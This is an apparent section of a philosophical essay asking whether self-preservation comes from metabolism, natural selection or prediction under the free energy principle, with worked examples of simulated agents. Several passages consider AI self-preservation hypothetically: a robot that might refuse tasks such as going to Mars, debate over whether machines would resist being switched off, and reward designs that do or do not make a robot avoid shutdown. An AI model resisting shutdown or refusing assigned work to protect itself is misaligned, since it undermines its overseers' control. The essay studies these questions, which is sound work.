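People who hold the metabolic view generally treat self-maintenance as more basic than natural selection. *Biological Organization*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, explains living systems mainly by their physiology and behaviour "rather than evolution". In Nave's example, the bacterium ought to avoid alcohol because of how it works now, whatever happened to its ancestors. She also quotes Moreno and Mossio's argument that living things needed some ability to regulate themselves before they could become complex, because otherwise a disturbance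 would have been more likely to destroy them than to add complexity.

Constraint closure may provide some of this regulation without a separate control mechanism. In one of Nave's examples, a cell's chemical activity raises the pressure inside it, which changes how much the membrane lets through. Waste then leaves faster and the pressure falls. But swimming away from a poison takes more than this kind of automatic adjustment. Nave accepts that constraint closure doesn't entail regulation, but argues that a system that has it could hardly last in a changing world without regulation.

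This argument is about which cells would have survived, and natural selection is the obvious explanation for how those cells acquired the regulation. A cell's precariousness explains why it can die, but not why it acts to stay alive.

Nave also gives evolution a large role in the history of life. An engineer can build a machine one part at a time, but the parts of a cell all need one another from the start. She therefore thinks building an organism is almost impossible, and the only option is to start with a protocell, a primitive forerunner of a cell, and "wait billions of years". If so, evolution may be the only practical way to produce something that has its own existence as a goal, even though having evolved isn't what gives it that goal.

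Animals that sacrifice themselves are harder for this view to explain. Nave says that, for any particular organism, continued self-production is the only ultimate requirement that can't change. The male redback spider violates it when he offers himself to the female to eat, and so does the salmon when it spends its reserves on breeding instead of repair.

A defender could look for a larger system that rebuilds itself. In the interview, Nave suggests studying how single cells gave up some of their autonomy when they combined into larger bodies. A similar argument could apply to a honeybee colony, which replaces the workers that die defending it, but not to a male redback, which doesn't belong to any such collective.

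Chollat-Namy and Montévil propose instead that cells multiply and move unless something causes them to do otherwise. Reproduction would then be as basic as self-maintenance, so it would be less surprising if an animal gave up one for the other. But this doesn't explain why a male antechinus stops looking after himself while a female in the same nest does not, since both have precarious bodies. The evolutionary view explains the difference in terms of offspring numbers, and a supporter of the metabolic view has to rely on the same explanation.

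### A robot with something to lose

Di Paolo thinks people could conceivably build a machine that cared about its survival. He told Quanta Magazine that it would need a body, though not a human-shaped one. The body's parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with their surroundings, with no guarantee that this arrangement would last. The magazine adds that today's language models don't meet this condition, because nothing a model writes helps maintain the model.

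Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it uses them, but using them can make it overheat. It also needs those skills to restore its temperature and energy. If someone gave this robot a job, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

Even this robot might not qualify by Nave's standard. Its skills would fade, but its motors and casing, if ordinary, would last without any effort on its part, as the digger and the waterwheel do. Nave makes a similar objection to the definition of autonomy that Di Paolo and others use, which requires processes that depend on one another but takes for granted the structures that carry them out. Supporters of the metabolic view therefore disagree about how much of a body has to be at stake.

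Quanta's journalist concludes that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal, and that Hinton is therefore wrong to think a machine would derive it from its tasks. The magazine's quotation from Di Paolo supports a narrower claim, that a system that intrinsically cared would not put completing your goals first and existing second. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what a system that doesn't care will do.

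A defender of the instrumental view can point to the control centre, which on Nave's account cares about nothing and still keeps itself supplied with power. The robot with ten jobs ahead goes to the charger because it will then get more jobs done, and it would do so even if its body could last a century without power. To predict whether it will resist being switched off, we need to know how it chooses its actions, not whether it has anything to lose. Mitchell, who rejects Hinton's argument, made a similar point when she told Quanta that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects even if they were only playing a role.

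Nave could accept all of this. She denies that the robot is *trying* to survive, not that it goes to the charger.

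## Does the theory explain survival or only describe survivors?

Suppose an engineer builds 1,000 machines and leaves them running in a building full of staircases. Each machine has one fixed habit. Half of them stop when the floor drops away in front of them, and survive each day with probability 0.99. The other half keep rolling, and survive each day with probability 0.9. Nobody repairs or copies any of them. After 30 days the numbers still running are about

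500 × 0.99³⁰ = 370 and 500 × 0.9³⁰ = 21,

so some 95 per cent of the survivors have the protective habit.

Nearly all the machines that have lasted to day 30 act to preserve themselves, because most of the machines without that habit have fallen down the stairs. A visitor who arrived that day might conclude that machines that last act to preserve themselves. But none of these machines predicts anything, and none acquired its habit by lasting.

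The predictive view starts from the claim that things that last keep their surprisal low. Every machine still running on day 30 has been running the whole time, so on its record so far "running" has a probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero. This is true of both the 21 lucky machines and the 370 careful ones. A defender can answer that machines relying on luck eventually fail. This is correct, since after 60 days about 274 careful machines and one lucky one remain. So the longer something has lasted in a dangerous place, the better the evidence that something protects it. But the careful machines are protected by their habit of stopping. Adding that they also lasted because their surprisal was low only repeats that they lasted.

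### Selection without offspring

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle would call what happened on the stairs a kind of natural selection. In *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014), he argued that traits that promote survival become more common among survivors even if nothing reproduces. Lenton and colleagues applied the idea to ecosystems and societies in *Survival of the Systems* (2021). A rainforest has no offspring, but its trees release water that falls again as rain, and forests with such feedbacks may outlast those without them.

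This kind of selection is weaker than the kind that needs inheritance. The number of careful machines can never rise above the original 500, whereas careful mice can multiply. It also can't produce a habit that no machine had at the start, unless the machines change over time. If they do change, the careful ones have more time to pick up further improvements, because they last 100 days on average and the others only 10.

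If Doolittle is right, a defender of the evolutionary view can explain why lasting things so often protect themselves, even when they have no ancestors. The explanation doesn't involve prediction. It also doesn't show that only selection can produce self-protection, since the engineer built it in.

### A pendulum in a draught

Draughts push a hanging pendulum about, and gravity pulls it back towards the vertical. If the pendulum is heavily damped, it moves on average towards states with lower surprisal, as the body's temperature did in the earlier example. Nave and other critics object that if this were enough for self-preservation, pendulums would have it.

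If the draught stays the same and the variance of the pendulum's angle halves, we can infer from the mathematics that the pull towards the vertical has doubled. But the formula would be the same whether the pull came from gravity, a spring or a brain.

It also matters which states we measure. A pendulum tied to one side would be in a position of very high surprisal but would still be undamaged, and one that hangs still may have a string that is about to snap. If we measured the condition of the string instead, we would find it nearly always whole, but nothing the pendulum does keeps it whole. A goldfish that stays in its usual states stays alive, but that is a fact about fish that the formula doesn't include, so a supporter of the predictive view has to add it.

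### The steam engine's governor

James Watt's governor is a harder case, because it regulates something. A steam engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as a device that controls an engine without computing anything.

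Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that the governor can still be described as an active inference agent. In their description, the observation is the angle of the governor's arms, *ψ*. The generative model contains a hidden state that drifts back towards a set angle, *ψ*₀, which depends on the engine's load. Apart from a constant, the free energy is half the sum of two squared errors, each weighted by confidence. The first error is the difference between the observed angle and the estimated one, and the second is how far the estimate departs from the drift that the model predicts.

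Baltieri and colleagues then make the drift extremely fast. The belief locks on to *ψ*₀ and no observation can shift it, so only action can reduce the free energy any further. The rule for action becomes

rate of change = −constant × (*ψ* − *ψ*₀).

With the constant chosen to suit the engine's flywheel, this is the standard textbook equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state. The governor even keeps its expectation fixed and changes only the world, as the predictive view requires.

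They regard the generative model as the observer's tool, and don't conclude that governors think. They call it a category mistake to look for such a model inside the governor, and compare this to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it applies the right force. The same mathematics would also let us treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

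Even if we count the governor as a predictive agent, its expectation is about an angle, not its own existence. It helps preserve itself when it keeps the engine from running so fast that it flies apart, but only because the set angle happens to suit the engine. By the equations Baltieri and colleagues use, a governor with arms a quarter as long and the same set angle would hold the engine at twice the speed. That would quadruple the stress in the flywheel's rim. If the flywheel then burst, the governor would have been reducing its free energy correctly until then. So if governors count, being a predictive agent doesn't entail self-preservation.

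The alternative is to set a higher standard. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between *being* a model of the environment and *having* one. A governor is a model in the first sense, from an observer's point of view. We have good reason to say that a system has a model if saying so leads us to new, testable predictions. Suppose a bell always rings ten seconds before the load on the engine goes up. A controller that had learned a model of this could open the valve when the bell rang, but a governor would open it only once the engine slowed.

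This standard seems right for predictive agents, which by definition *use* a model. But under it, the argument from things that last can't show that either the governor or the learning controller has a model, because the argument applies equally to both.

### A boundary in the map or in the world

The argument also needs a Markov blanket. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) argues that people use the term in two ways. Statisticians use it for a set of variables in a model that, once known, makes other variables irrelevant to a prediction. For example, if you know that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained may not help you predict whether your shoes will get wet. The wetness of the pavement is then a blanket between the rain and the shoes, but it isn't the boundary of an agent. The free energy literature often uses the term for a real boundary between a self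 and the world, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the mathematics of the first use doesn't justify the second.

Friston's collaborators Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) reply in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that the principle is not about what things "really are". It starts from a stipulated definition of a thing, and scientists can then use the principle to model whatever fits that definition. This is a respectable way to build models, but if the boundary is part of a scientist's description, its existence can't by itself explain why an animal defends its skin.

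### How many systems qualify

Even as a description, the argument applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and his colleagues had used two definitions of the blanket that are not equivalent. One requires that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket. The other requires that, once you know the state of the blanket, knowing the inside gives you no more information about the outside.

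The outside and the inside can lack direct influence on each other and still be correlated once the state of the blanket is known, because effects can travel in loops. One of their examples has a single variable each for outside, senses, action and inside. The outside and the inside never influence each other directly, but given the state of the blanket, their correlation is about 0.15, where a true blanket would require zero. Another of their examples has the independence without this pattern of influence.

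Biehl and colleagues also proved by counterexample that the central step in Friston's 2013 paper fails. That step reads a belief about the outside into the internal states of any such system. They found systems that meet both definitions of a blanket but for which no suitable belief exists. In other systems a suitable belief exists, but it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. They point out that this doesn't affect researchers who *assume* an agent that minimises free energy and work out what it will do. The low-battery calculation, for example, is unaffected. They dispute the claim that such agents must appear wherever things last.

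Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept some of the criticisms but reply that none is fatal. They say that the principle applies only where both definitions hold together, and admit that the early papers did not make this explicit. They also argue that the gap between the system's belief and the correct one can be any size, provided it is roughly the same everywhere, because the motion depends only on slopes. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this uniformity. Finally, they clarify that the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, not to the internal state at any one moment.

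Biehl and colleagues regard this last version as a different theory. They doubt that the inside encodes the belief, because someone could work out that average from the blanket alone.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the assumptions hold. They studied the simplest systems that could qualify, in which the parts respond in proportion to one another and affect one another only weakly. Even there, the assumptions held only in a very narrow range of cases, in which agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. Living things don't have this symmetry. A cell membrane, for instance, has different molecules on its two faces. They think it unlikely that more complicated systems would meet the assumptions more often, though they leave this to future work.

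Aguilera and colleagues' second objection is that a system's average motion can hide how it actually moves. Suppose that half the times a thermometer in a house reads 18 degrees, the house is warming up, and the other half it is cooling down at the same rate. The average change at that reading is zero, even though the temperature is always changing. What happens next depends on what has just happened, and the average leaves that out. They give an example in which a system spirals in towards a resting point while the average points away from it. A stricter reading of the theory says that the most likely state itself follows the free energy. For their weakly linked systems, the mathematics of that reading worked only if there were no random disturbances and the agent watched its surroundings without affecting them, in which case it could hardly protect itself.

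Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results as accurate, but reply that the strict reading was never intended and that an unfortunate choice of notation had suggested it. They add that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or we can merely describe them as doing so. Critics had said much the same for years, so the two sides are closer on this point than the tone of the debate suggests.

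Whether real systems have blankets is less settled. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) worked out exactly when a pattern of influence produces a blanket in systems whose states follow a bell curve, but they left it to others to check whether realistic models meet those conditions. A more optimistic reply, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), cites work in which the chance of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gains variables, though that work uses "soft" blankets, which only approximately separate a system from its surroundings. Another answer is to let the boundary move. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to an earlier focus on fixed blankets, which are a poor fit for flames and organisms because these have moving boundaries and exchange matter with their surroundings.

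These repairs may well make the principle more useful to modellers, but they both help and hurt the predictive view. The argument may not apply to living things at all if only strict, fixed blankets count. Counting leaky and moving blankets makes it apply to living things, but also to much else, probably including the candle flame that Friston once excluded. Having such a blanket then won't explain what a mouse does to stay alive, because a candle flame probably has one too.

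### From states to paths

The older argument also assumed that a system's long-run statistics stabilize, which is hard to apply to anything that dies. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They assign probabilities to whole paths through time, so surprisal measures the improbability of a path rather than of a state. The most probable path is the one the system would take if there were no random disturbances.

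Friston and colleagues also sort systems into kinds, and no longer say that all of them look like agents. Inert systems have no active states. In "strange" systems, active states affect internal states only through the senses, as if a robot could learn that its wheels had turned only by looking at them. Such a system has to infer its own actions as well as the state of the world, and will look as though it plans. They suggest that strange systems may be the right model for sentient behaviour. This improves the theory by giving a reason to treat a mouse differently from a stone.

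The newer version of the theory, which describes paths instead of states, loosens the link between low surprisal and staying alive. In the older version, a living thing's typical states were ones in which it was alive, but a typical path can end in death. A Pacific salmon typically swims upriver to its spawning ground and dies there, so turning back to save itself would be a very improbable path. The newer version can therefore describe salmon better than the older one could, because it fits self-sacrifice as easily as self-preservation. The modeller has to find out which of the two is characteristic of the animal.

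### Principles and process theories

Defenders of the free energy principle answer the complaint that it restates the obvious by saying that it isn't meant to be an empirical law. Hohwy compares it to the principle of least action, which, as Friston and colleagues point out, gives you what you need to simulate any particular throw of a ball but doesn't tell you how to throw one. They accept that, as mathematics, the free energy principle can't be false. Experiments can test process theories, which describe how a particular kind of system works. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) counts active inference among them, along with predictive coding, according to which brains pass prediction errors from one level to the next. Hohwy thinks the evidence for such theories in humans is promising but not yet conclusive.

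The comparison with physics is fair, and the low-battery robot shows how the roles of a principle and a process theory differ. One process theory of the robot is that it scores plans by expected free energy, gives "running" a prior probability of 0.99, and chooses with the random rule described earlier. This theory predicts that the robot will recharge about 83 per cent of the time. If the robot recharged only half the time, that would refute the process theory but not the principle.

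However, the modeller could change the prior from 0.99 to 0.8, and the predicted rate would drop to exactly 50 per cent. To test the revised theory, we would have to keep the prior at 0.8 and change something else. If the risk of losing power for good fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the revised theory would predict that the robot recharges about 44 per cent of the time, while the original would predict 60 per cent. An afternoon's observation could refute either prediction.

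A process theory of the robot is testable because it claims that the robot prefers to keep running and acts on that preference. The free energy principle doesn't supply that claim. It would fit a rival process theory, in which the robot prefers to be off and acts accordingly, just as well. So calling the free energy principle a principle answers the objection that it is a failed empirical law, but an explanation of self-preservation has to come from somewhere else.

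### How strong a claim is left

At least on this argument, predictive agency does not *entail* self-preservation, because pendulums and badly adjusted governors can look as if they are reducing free energy without protecting themselves. No one disputed the weakest claim, that predictive agency *allows* self-preservation.

The claim that predictive agents are *likely* to preserve themselves is easier to defend, provided it is about agents that have already lasted a long time in dangerous surroundings. The machines on the stairs show why, but they also show that prediction need not play any part in survival. If half the machines in each group had carried an accurate model of the building that never affected their steering, half of the survivors on day 30 would have carried one too. A model that did steer them away from the stairs would have helped them survive, as would any other means of avoiding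 the stairs.

The claim also doesn't apply to newly built agents. Someone who picked a machine at random on the first morning would have had an even chance of getting one that stops at the stairs.

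## Where does the preference for staying alive come from?

The low-battery robot went to its charger because an engineer had given it a preference prior of 0.99 for running and 0.01 for being off. The formula works just as well with other numbers, and with some of them the same robot, using the same accurate model, neglects its survival or even works against it.

### The robot with other priors

Suppose the engineer chooses a flat prior, which assigns 0.5 to running and 0.5 to off. Carrying on leads to each outcome with probability 0.5, which matches the prior, so its risk is zero. Recharging makes running certain, so its risk is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. The robot chooses the action with the lower risk, so it carries on, with a 50% chance of losing power permanently.

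Or suppose the engineer reverses the original prior, with 0.01 for running and 0.99 for off. Carrying on then scores

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61,

and recharging scores ln(1/0.01), or about 4.61, so the robot again takes the risk. If it could reach its own off switch, pressing it would score only about 0.01, and the robot would do that instead.

| Prior for running | Score for carrying on | Score for recharging | How often the robot recharges |
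|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 5% |

(The last column uses the random choice rule described earlier, with only these two plans on offer.)

Even a robot that prefers running may not protect itself. With a prior of 0.7 for running, it favours running over being off by more than two to one, yet it still chooses a gamble that could leave it off. This is because the formula scores a plan by how closely its outcome probabilities match the preferred proportions, and a certainty of running is a poor match for 70 per cent. The robot prefers certainty to the gamble only when the prior is above 0.8.

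A defender of the predictive view can reply that robots with low priors for running won't last long. But this is the same sorting that happened on the stairs, and it doesn't depend on prediction.

Another reply is that a robot could get its preferences from its own predictions instead of from an engineer. Alex Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes a version of active inference in which one generative model supplies both the predictions and the preferences. The agent's preference for an outcome is the probability it gives that outcome, averaged over the actions it might take. If the robot thinks it is equally likely to carry on or recharge, it expects to be running tomorrow with probability 0.75, and this becomes its prior. Carrying on then scores 0.14 and recharging 0.29, so it carries on, because the lower score is preferred. If it thought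 it was more than 60 per cent likely to recharge, the prior would be above 0.8 and it would prefer to recharge. Prediction alone therefore strengthens whichever habit the robot already has.

### What a dead robot observes

In all these calculations, "off" is something the robot might observe. If the robot instead scores only the observations it will be there to make, all of them are "running" under either plan. With the original prior, both plans then score ln(1/0.99), so the robot has no preference between a safe night and an even chance of never starting up again.

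To get self-preservation out of the formula, a modeller has to include the robot's end as an outcome and say how bad it is. Comparing hidden states instead of observations, as Friston does in his monograph, makes "off" a more natural outcome to include, but the modeller still has to assign it a number.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) shows how much depends on that number. Its simulated agent lives on a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners. The agent can store 30 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains 15 from a meal. The food comes and goes, and the agent can only tell whether a corner has food by standing there. If its energy reaches zero, it can never move again. Its preference prior gives zero energy a probability of one in a million and treats all other energy levels and all positions alike.

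The agent adds up expected free energy over the future, giving each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. Since death lasts for ever, it needs a total score for everything after death. The prior implies

−ln(0.000001)/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,382.

When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty for dying to zero, most versions of the agent rated being nearly dead above being full of energy. The agent tries to minimize a total that grows with each step it lives, and dying without a penalty stops that growth. With a penalty of 1,382, the agent lived much longer but kept to a small part of the grid. The researchers settled on 100, which made it survive and explore, although by their formula this implies a probability of 0.37 for death instead of one in a million.

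Agents that nearly always took the best-scoring action behaved much the same at all three settings. But their prior still assigned a one-in-a-million probability to having zero energy, so they also strongly preferred not to starve.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent that wants only to avoid surprisal could seemingly do so by staying in a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredicted would ever happen. Critics of the free energy principle call this the dark room problem. It bears on survival because an animal that stayed there would starve.

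*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If an agent's probabilities only record how often it has had each sensation, the dark room is the best place for it. If the agent starts with a richer interpretation of the world, it may well leave the room, but then the theory has to explain where that interpretation came from.

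Friston answers that an animal whose model predicts food and movement will find an empty dark room surprising and leave. Some animals live in caves, and their models predict darkness.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among 20 sights in a meadow. Darkness has a surprisal of 4.61 and each meadow sight has 3.01, so an animal that minimised the surprisal of each observation would stay in the meadow. But if the meadow had 200 sights, each would have a surprisal of 5.31, and the same animal would go back into the dark, even though it expects to be there only one per cent of the time.

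Expected free energy removes this difficulty because its risk term compares whole patterns of observations. Staying in the dark scores 4.61, while living in either meadow, where all the sights are equally common, scores about 0.01. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also uses expected free energy to solve the problem, and adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the room.

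So a surprise-minimiser can leave the dark room, provided it has the right expectations. Thornton worries that too many other expectations would also let it minimise surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another does nothing, because it expects pictures to consist of blobs. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag in a back room, which fits its expectations about texture. The last one recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and runs away.

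### Hunger, optimism and pessimism

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that hunger wouldn't necessarily make an animal that minimizes prediction error leave the dark room. Hunger is predictable, so it needn't cause any prediction error. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who in *What do predictive coders want?* imagines lying in the room with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

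They also object to the idea that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. They argue that either people make no such prediction, or the theory's defenders can explain any behaviour by inventing a prediction to fit it. They compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it "self-reinforcing". The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation would fit any behaviour.

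Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that useful predictions are optimistic. A starving body keeps predicting a healthy level of blood sugar, and the mismatch with the actual level drives the animal to look for food. The body doesn't lower this prediction during a famine because the prediction has high precision, meaning that the brain gives it a lot of weight relative to the evidence. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from other people. A hunger striker's political conviction can temporarily outweigh the body's predictions about food.

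*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that an agent that minimises its prediction error over the long term will explore, because what it learns outside will improve its later predictions. This may explain why an animal leaves the room. But an animal can be curious about a cliff edge too, and it won't necessarily keep away unless it also prefers not to fall.

In their reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that all the body's predictions come true. They say people would still want to leave this "Homeostatic Room". This is a good objection to a theory meant to explain everything people do, but a weak one to a theory meant to explain only survival, because anyone who stayed in the room would survive.

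Pessimistic predictions are a problem for the idea that people simply act to make their predictions come true. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash to prevent it, but if the idea were right, they would drink more. A patient who expects to die of an illness usually looks for treatment.

Active inference can account for the patient because it keeps the forecast for each plan, *Q*, separate from the preference prior, *P*. The patient forecasts death under most plans, prefers life, and picks the plan whose forecast best matches that preference. But then *P* functions as a desire, even if we call it a prior. Sun and Firestone similarly say that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it is about something the person wants.

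### Evolution as the source of the priors

Friston's school traces *P* to evolution, at least in animals. In the 2012 conversation, Friston says that evolution "equips agents with (adaptive) prior beliefs" that define what is surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of priors that natural selection can supply. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that an organism starts with expectations about the states it should be in, based on what it needs to stay viable, and that everything else follows from minimising long-term prediction error.

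This concedes much of the evolutionary view's first claim, that selection put self-preservation into living things. If selection gave an animal its aversion to dehydration, prediction explains how the animal finds water when it is thirsty, but not why it minds being thirsty. Hohwy could still be right that self-evidencing did not evolve. A salmon and a goldfish could both be self-evidencing even though only the goldfish expects to be alive after breeding.

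Nothing here supports the second claim, that only selection could produce this preference. In the 2012 conversation, Friston also mentions development and learning as sources of expectations, and says that a designer could choose the best camera robot just as selection would. Similarly, the engineer who typed in 0.99 supplied a preference that an animal would inherit from its ancestors.

Friston would not regard this as a concession, because he thinks natural selection itself minimises free energy over many generations. He says some people consider fitness and low free energy the same thing. Clark is not convinced. He points out that many kinds of animal share a wood, and that we can't tell from the free energy principle which of them is best for that wood. He suspects that much about any creature depends on accidents of its history.

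It is also unclear whose free energy selection is supposed to minimise. Friston tells Clark that the longer an agent keeps its free energy low, the longer it exists. But Pacific salmon evolved a short life because it left them more offspring, so selection doesn't always minimise the free energy of the individual fish. If it instead minimises the free energy of the whole line of descent, a low value needn't mean that any particular fish tries to live.

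### Agents that minimise surprise

Simulated agents let researchers see how an agent behaves without an evolved drive. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and error, rewarding them more for reaching more familiar states. The reward was the logarithm of a state's probability under a model that the agent fitted to what it had already seen in that episode, and the researchers gave the agent no list of preferred states.

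One test was Tetris, in which blocks fall continually and the player loses if they pile up to the top. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, doing about as well as an agent penalized for losing. In scenes from the shooting game Doom, other agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human figure sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty instead made their human figures jump off.

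These agents learned to survive without being rewarded for it, which is the best experimental evidence for the predictive view. But Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose worlds that become disorderly unless the agent acts. In Tetris, a nearly empty board is more common than a full one, so an agent that avoids surprise also avoids losing.

They checked this by comparing how varied a game became under agents that sought novelty, agents that avoided surprise and agents that acted at random. On their scale, negative numbers mean that the game produces disorder by itself. Tetris scored −10.4, and Berzerk, an old arcade game, scored +14.3. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, and note that in a static world an agent may find a trivial way to keep everything predictable. For example, such an agent would have a reason to lose if losing led to a permanently black screen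 and it kept receiving rewards.

The same method can also produce other preferences if the agent starts with a different prior. When Berseth and colleagues filled the model beforehand with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent tried to arrange its Tetris blocks in a checkerboard.

### Agents that seek variety

The opposite aim can also keep an agent alive. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible, as measured by entropy. An agent that chooses evenly among nine actions has an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.20, at each step. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its entropy is ln 1, or zero, from then on.

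One experiment put such an agent in a building with four rooms and some food in each. When it had plenty of energy, it wandered through all four, and when it was running low, it went almost straight to the nearest food. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the building.

In another simulation, a variety-seeking mouse shared its space with a cat. The mouse learned to lead the cat around an obstacle to get it away from the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse with a simple reward for being alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. When the variety-seeking mouse was close to starving, it would risk being caught in order to eat.

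Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". They make clear that survival is an instrumental goal. The agent prefers to live only because it has to be alive to keep moving, so it can give up some safety for more variety. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the cart's pushes sometimes failed on one half of the track. Agents that also valued unpredictable results spent more time on that half, and under some settings this shortened their lives considerably.

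Kiefer objects that the survival instinct depends on an unrealistic picture of death as a state in which nothing changes. A dead body breaks down, and its parts can end up in a huge number of arrangements, so an agent that wanted as much variety as possible should find death attractive. If a decaying body moved at random among 1,000 states, its entropy would be ln 1,000, or about 6.91, at each step, compared with 2.20 for the living agent's choices.

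Most of the experiments avoid this result by counting only the variety of the agent's actions, and a dead agent doesn't act. Kiefer argues that the modeller has already separated the agent from its surroundings and decided that only the agent's choices count. The agent learns how to stay alive, but it prefers staying alive because of what the modeller chose to count.

Much the same applies to empowerment, the amount of influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. In the four-room building, agents that maximised empowerment went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, where they could reach many squares. They ate without being rewarded for it because an agent that has run out of energy, like a robot that is off, has no empowerment.

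### The newer comparisons

In 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested all three kinds of agent on the same grid. The active inference agent that chose least randomly lived for 4,883 steps on average and spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source, while the most random version lived for 539 steps. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

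To compare behaviour fairly, the researchers chose an active inference agent that lived about as long as the variety-seeking one. Per thousand steps, the variety-seeker travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The agents behaved quite differently, but the set-up gave each a reason to avoid zero energy. For the active inference agent, the reason was a low prior on zero energy, and for the others it was the rule that an agent without energy can't move.

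Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had already proved that, in a predictable world, an active inference agent of the kind they tested behaves exactly like one that receives a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and nothing once it is dead. In that case, the designer has specified the agent's preference for staying alive as explicitly as if they had rewarded survival directly.

A designer can also reward an agent for keeping its body in balance, for example by holding its energy and temperature near values the designer chooses. In a later essay, *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Kiefer observes that this could make an agent avoid death if dying first took it far outside its normal range. A robot rewarded for keeping its battery near 60 per cent would go to the charger when the battery ran down. But switching the robot off at 60 per cent would not take the battery out of range, so the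 reward would give the robot no reason to avoid being switched off unless the designer also penalised being off.

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tried to do without any such objective. Each of his simulated bacteria has a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers, which turns sensor readings into pushes. Each controller has a limited lifetime that runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller replaces it in the same body. The controllers receive no reward and can't observe how long they have left.

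In one version, the share of time spent near food rose from 3.4 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent over 100 lifetimes. In another, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors partway through. Controllers that could no longer change then steered away from the food, while a population that was still changing learned the new arrangement.

The bacteria had no instruction to stay near food, but Shkolnikov grants that letting some controllers last longer "supplies a fitness criterion". This is natural selection on a small scale, and it produced self-preserving behaviour in controllers far too simple to plan ahead, which supports the evolutionary view's first claim. The Tetris players, which were not produced by selection, are evidence against its second claim.

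### Kiefer on variety and mortality

In his later essay, Kiefer argues that even in living things the wish to stay alive is secondary. He thinks life at its most basic is movement that keeps itself going and tends towards variety. He compares it to a fire, which spreads wherever there is fuel and air, regardless of the shape of what it burns. He sees an animal's body and inherited drives as constraints that channel this movement, much as a stack of logs channels a fire.

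On this account, an animal avoids death because its constraints hold it in its usual states. Living things care about any particular form "only contingently". Kiefer points out that they grow, learn and alter their own habits, and that people can even change deep fears. He says that a cancer, by contrast, keeps one structure going whatever the consequences.

Kiefer and Nave agree that today's computer programs don't really want anything, but they disagree about what living things want. Nave thinks an organism's most basic goal is to keep producing itself, whereas Kiefer sees the organism as a temporary form of something more general.

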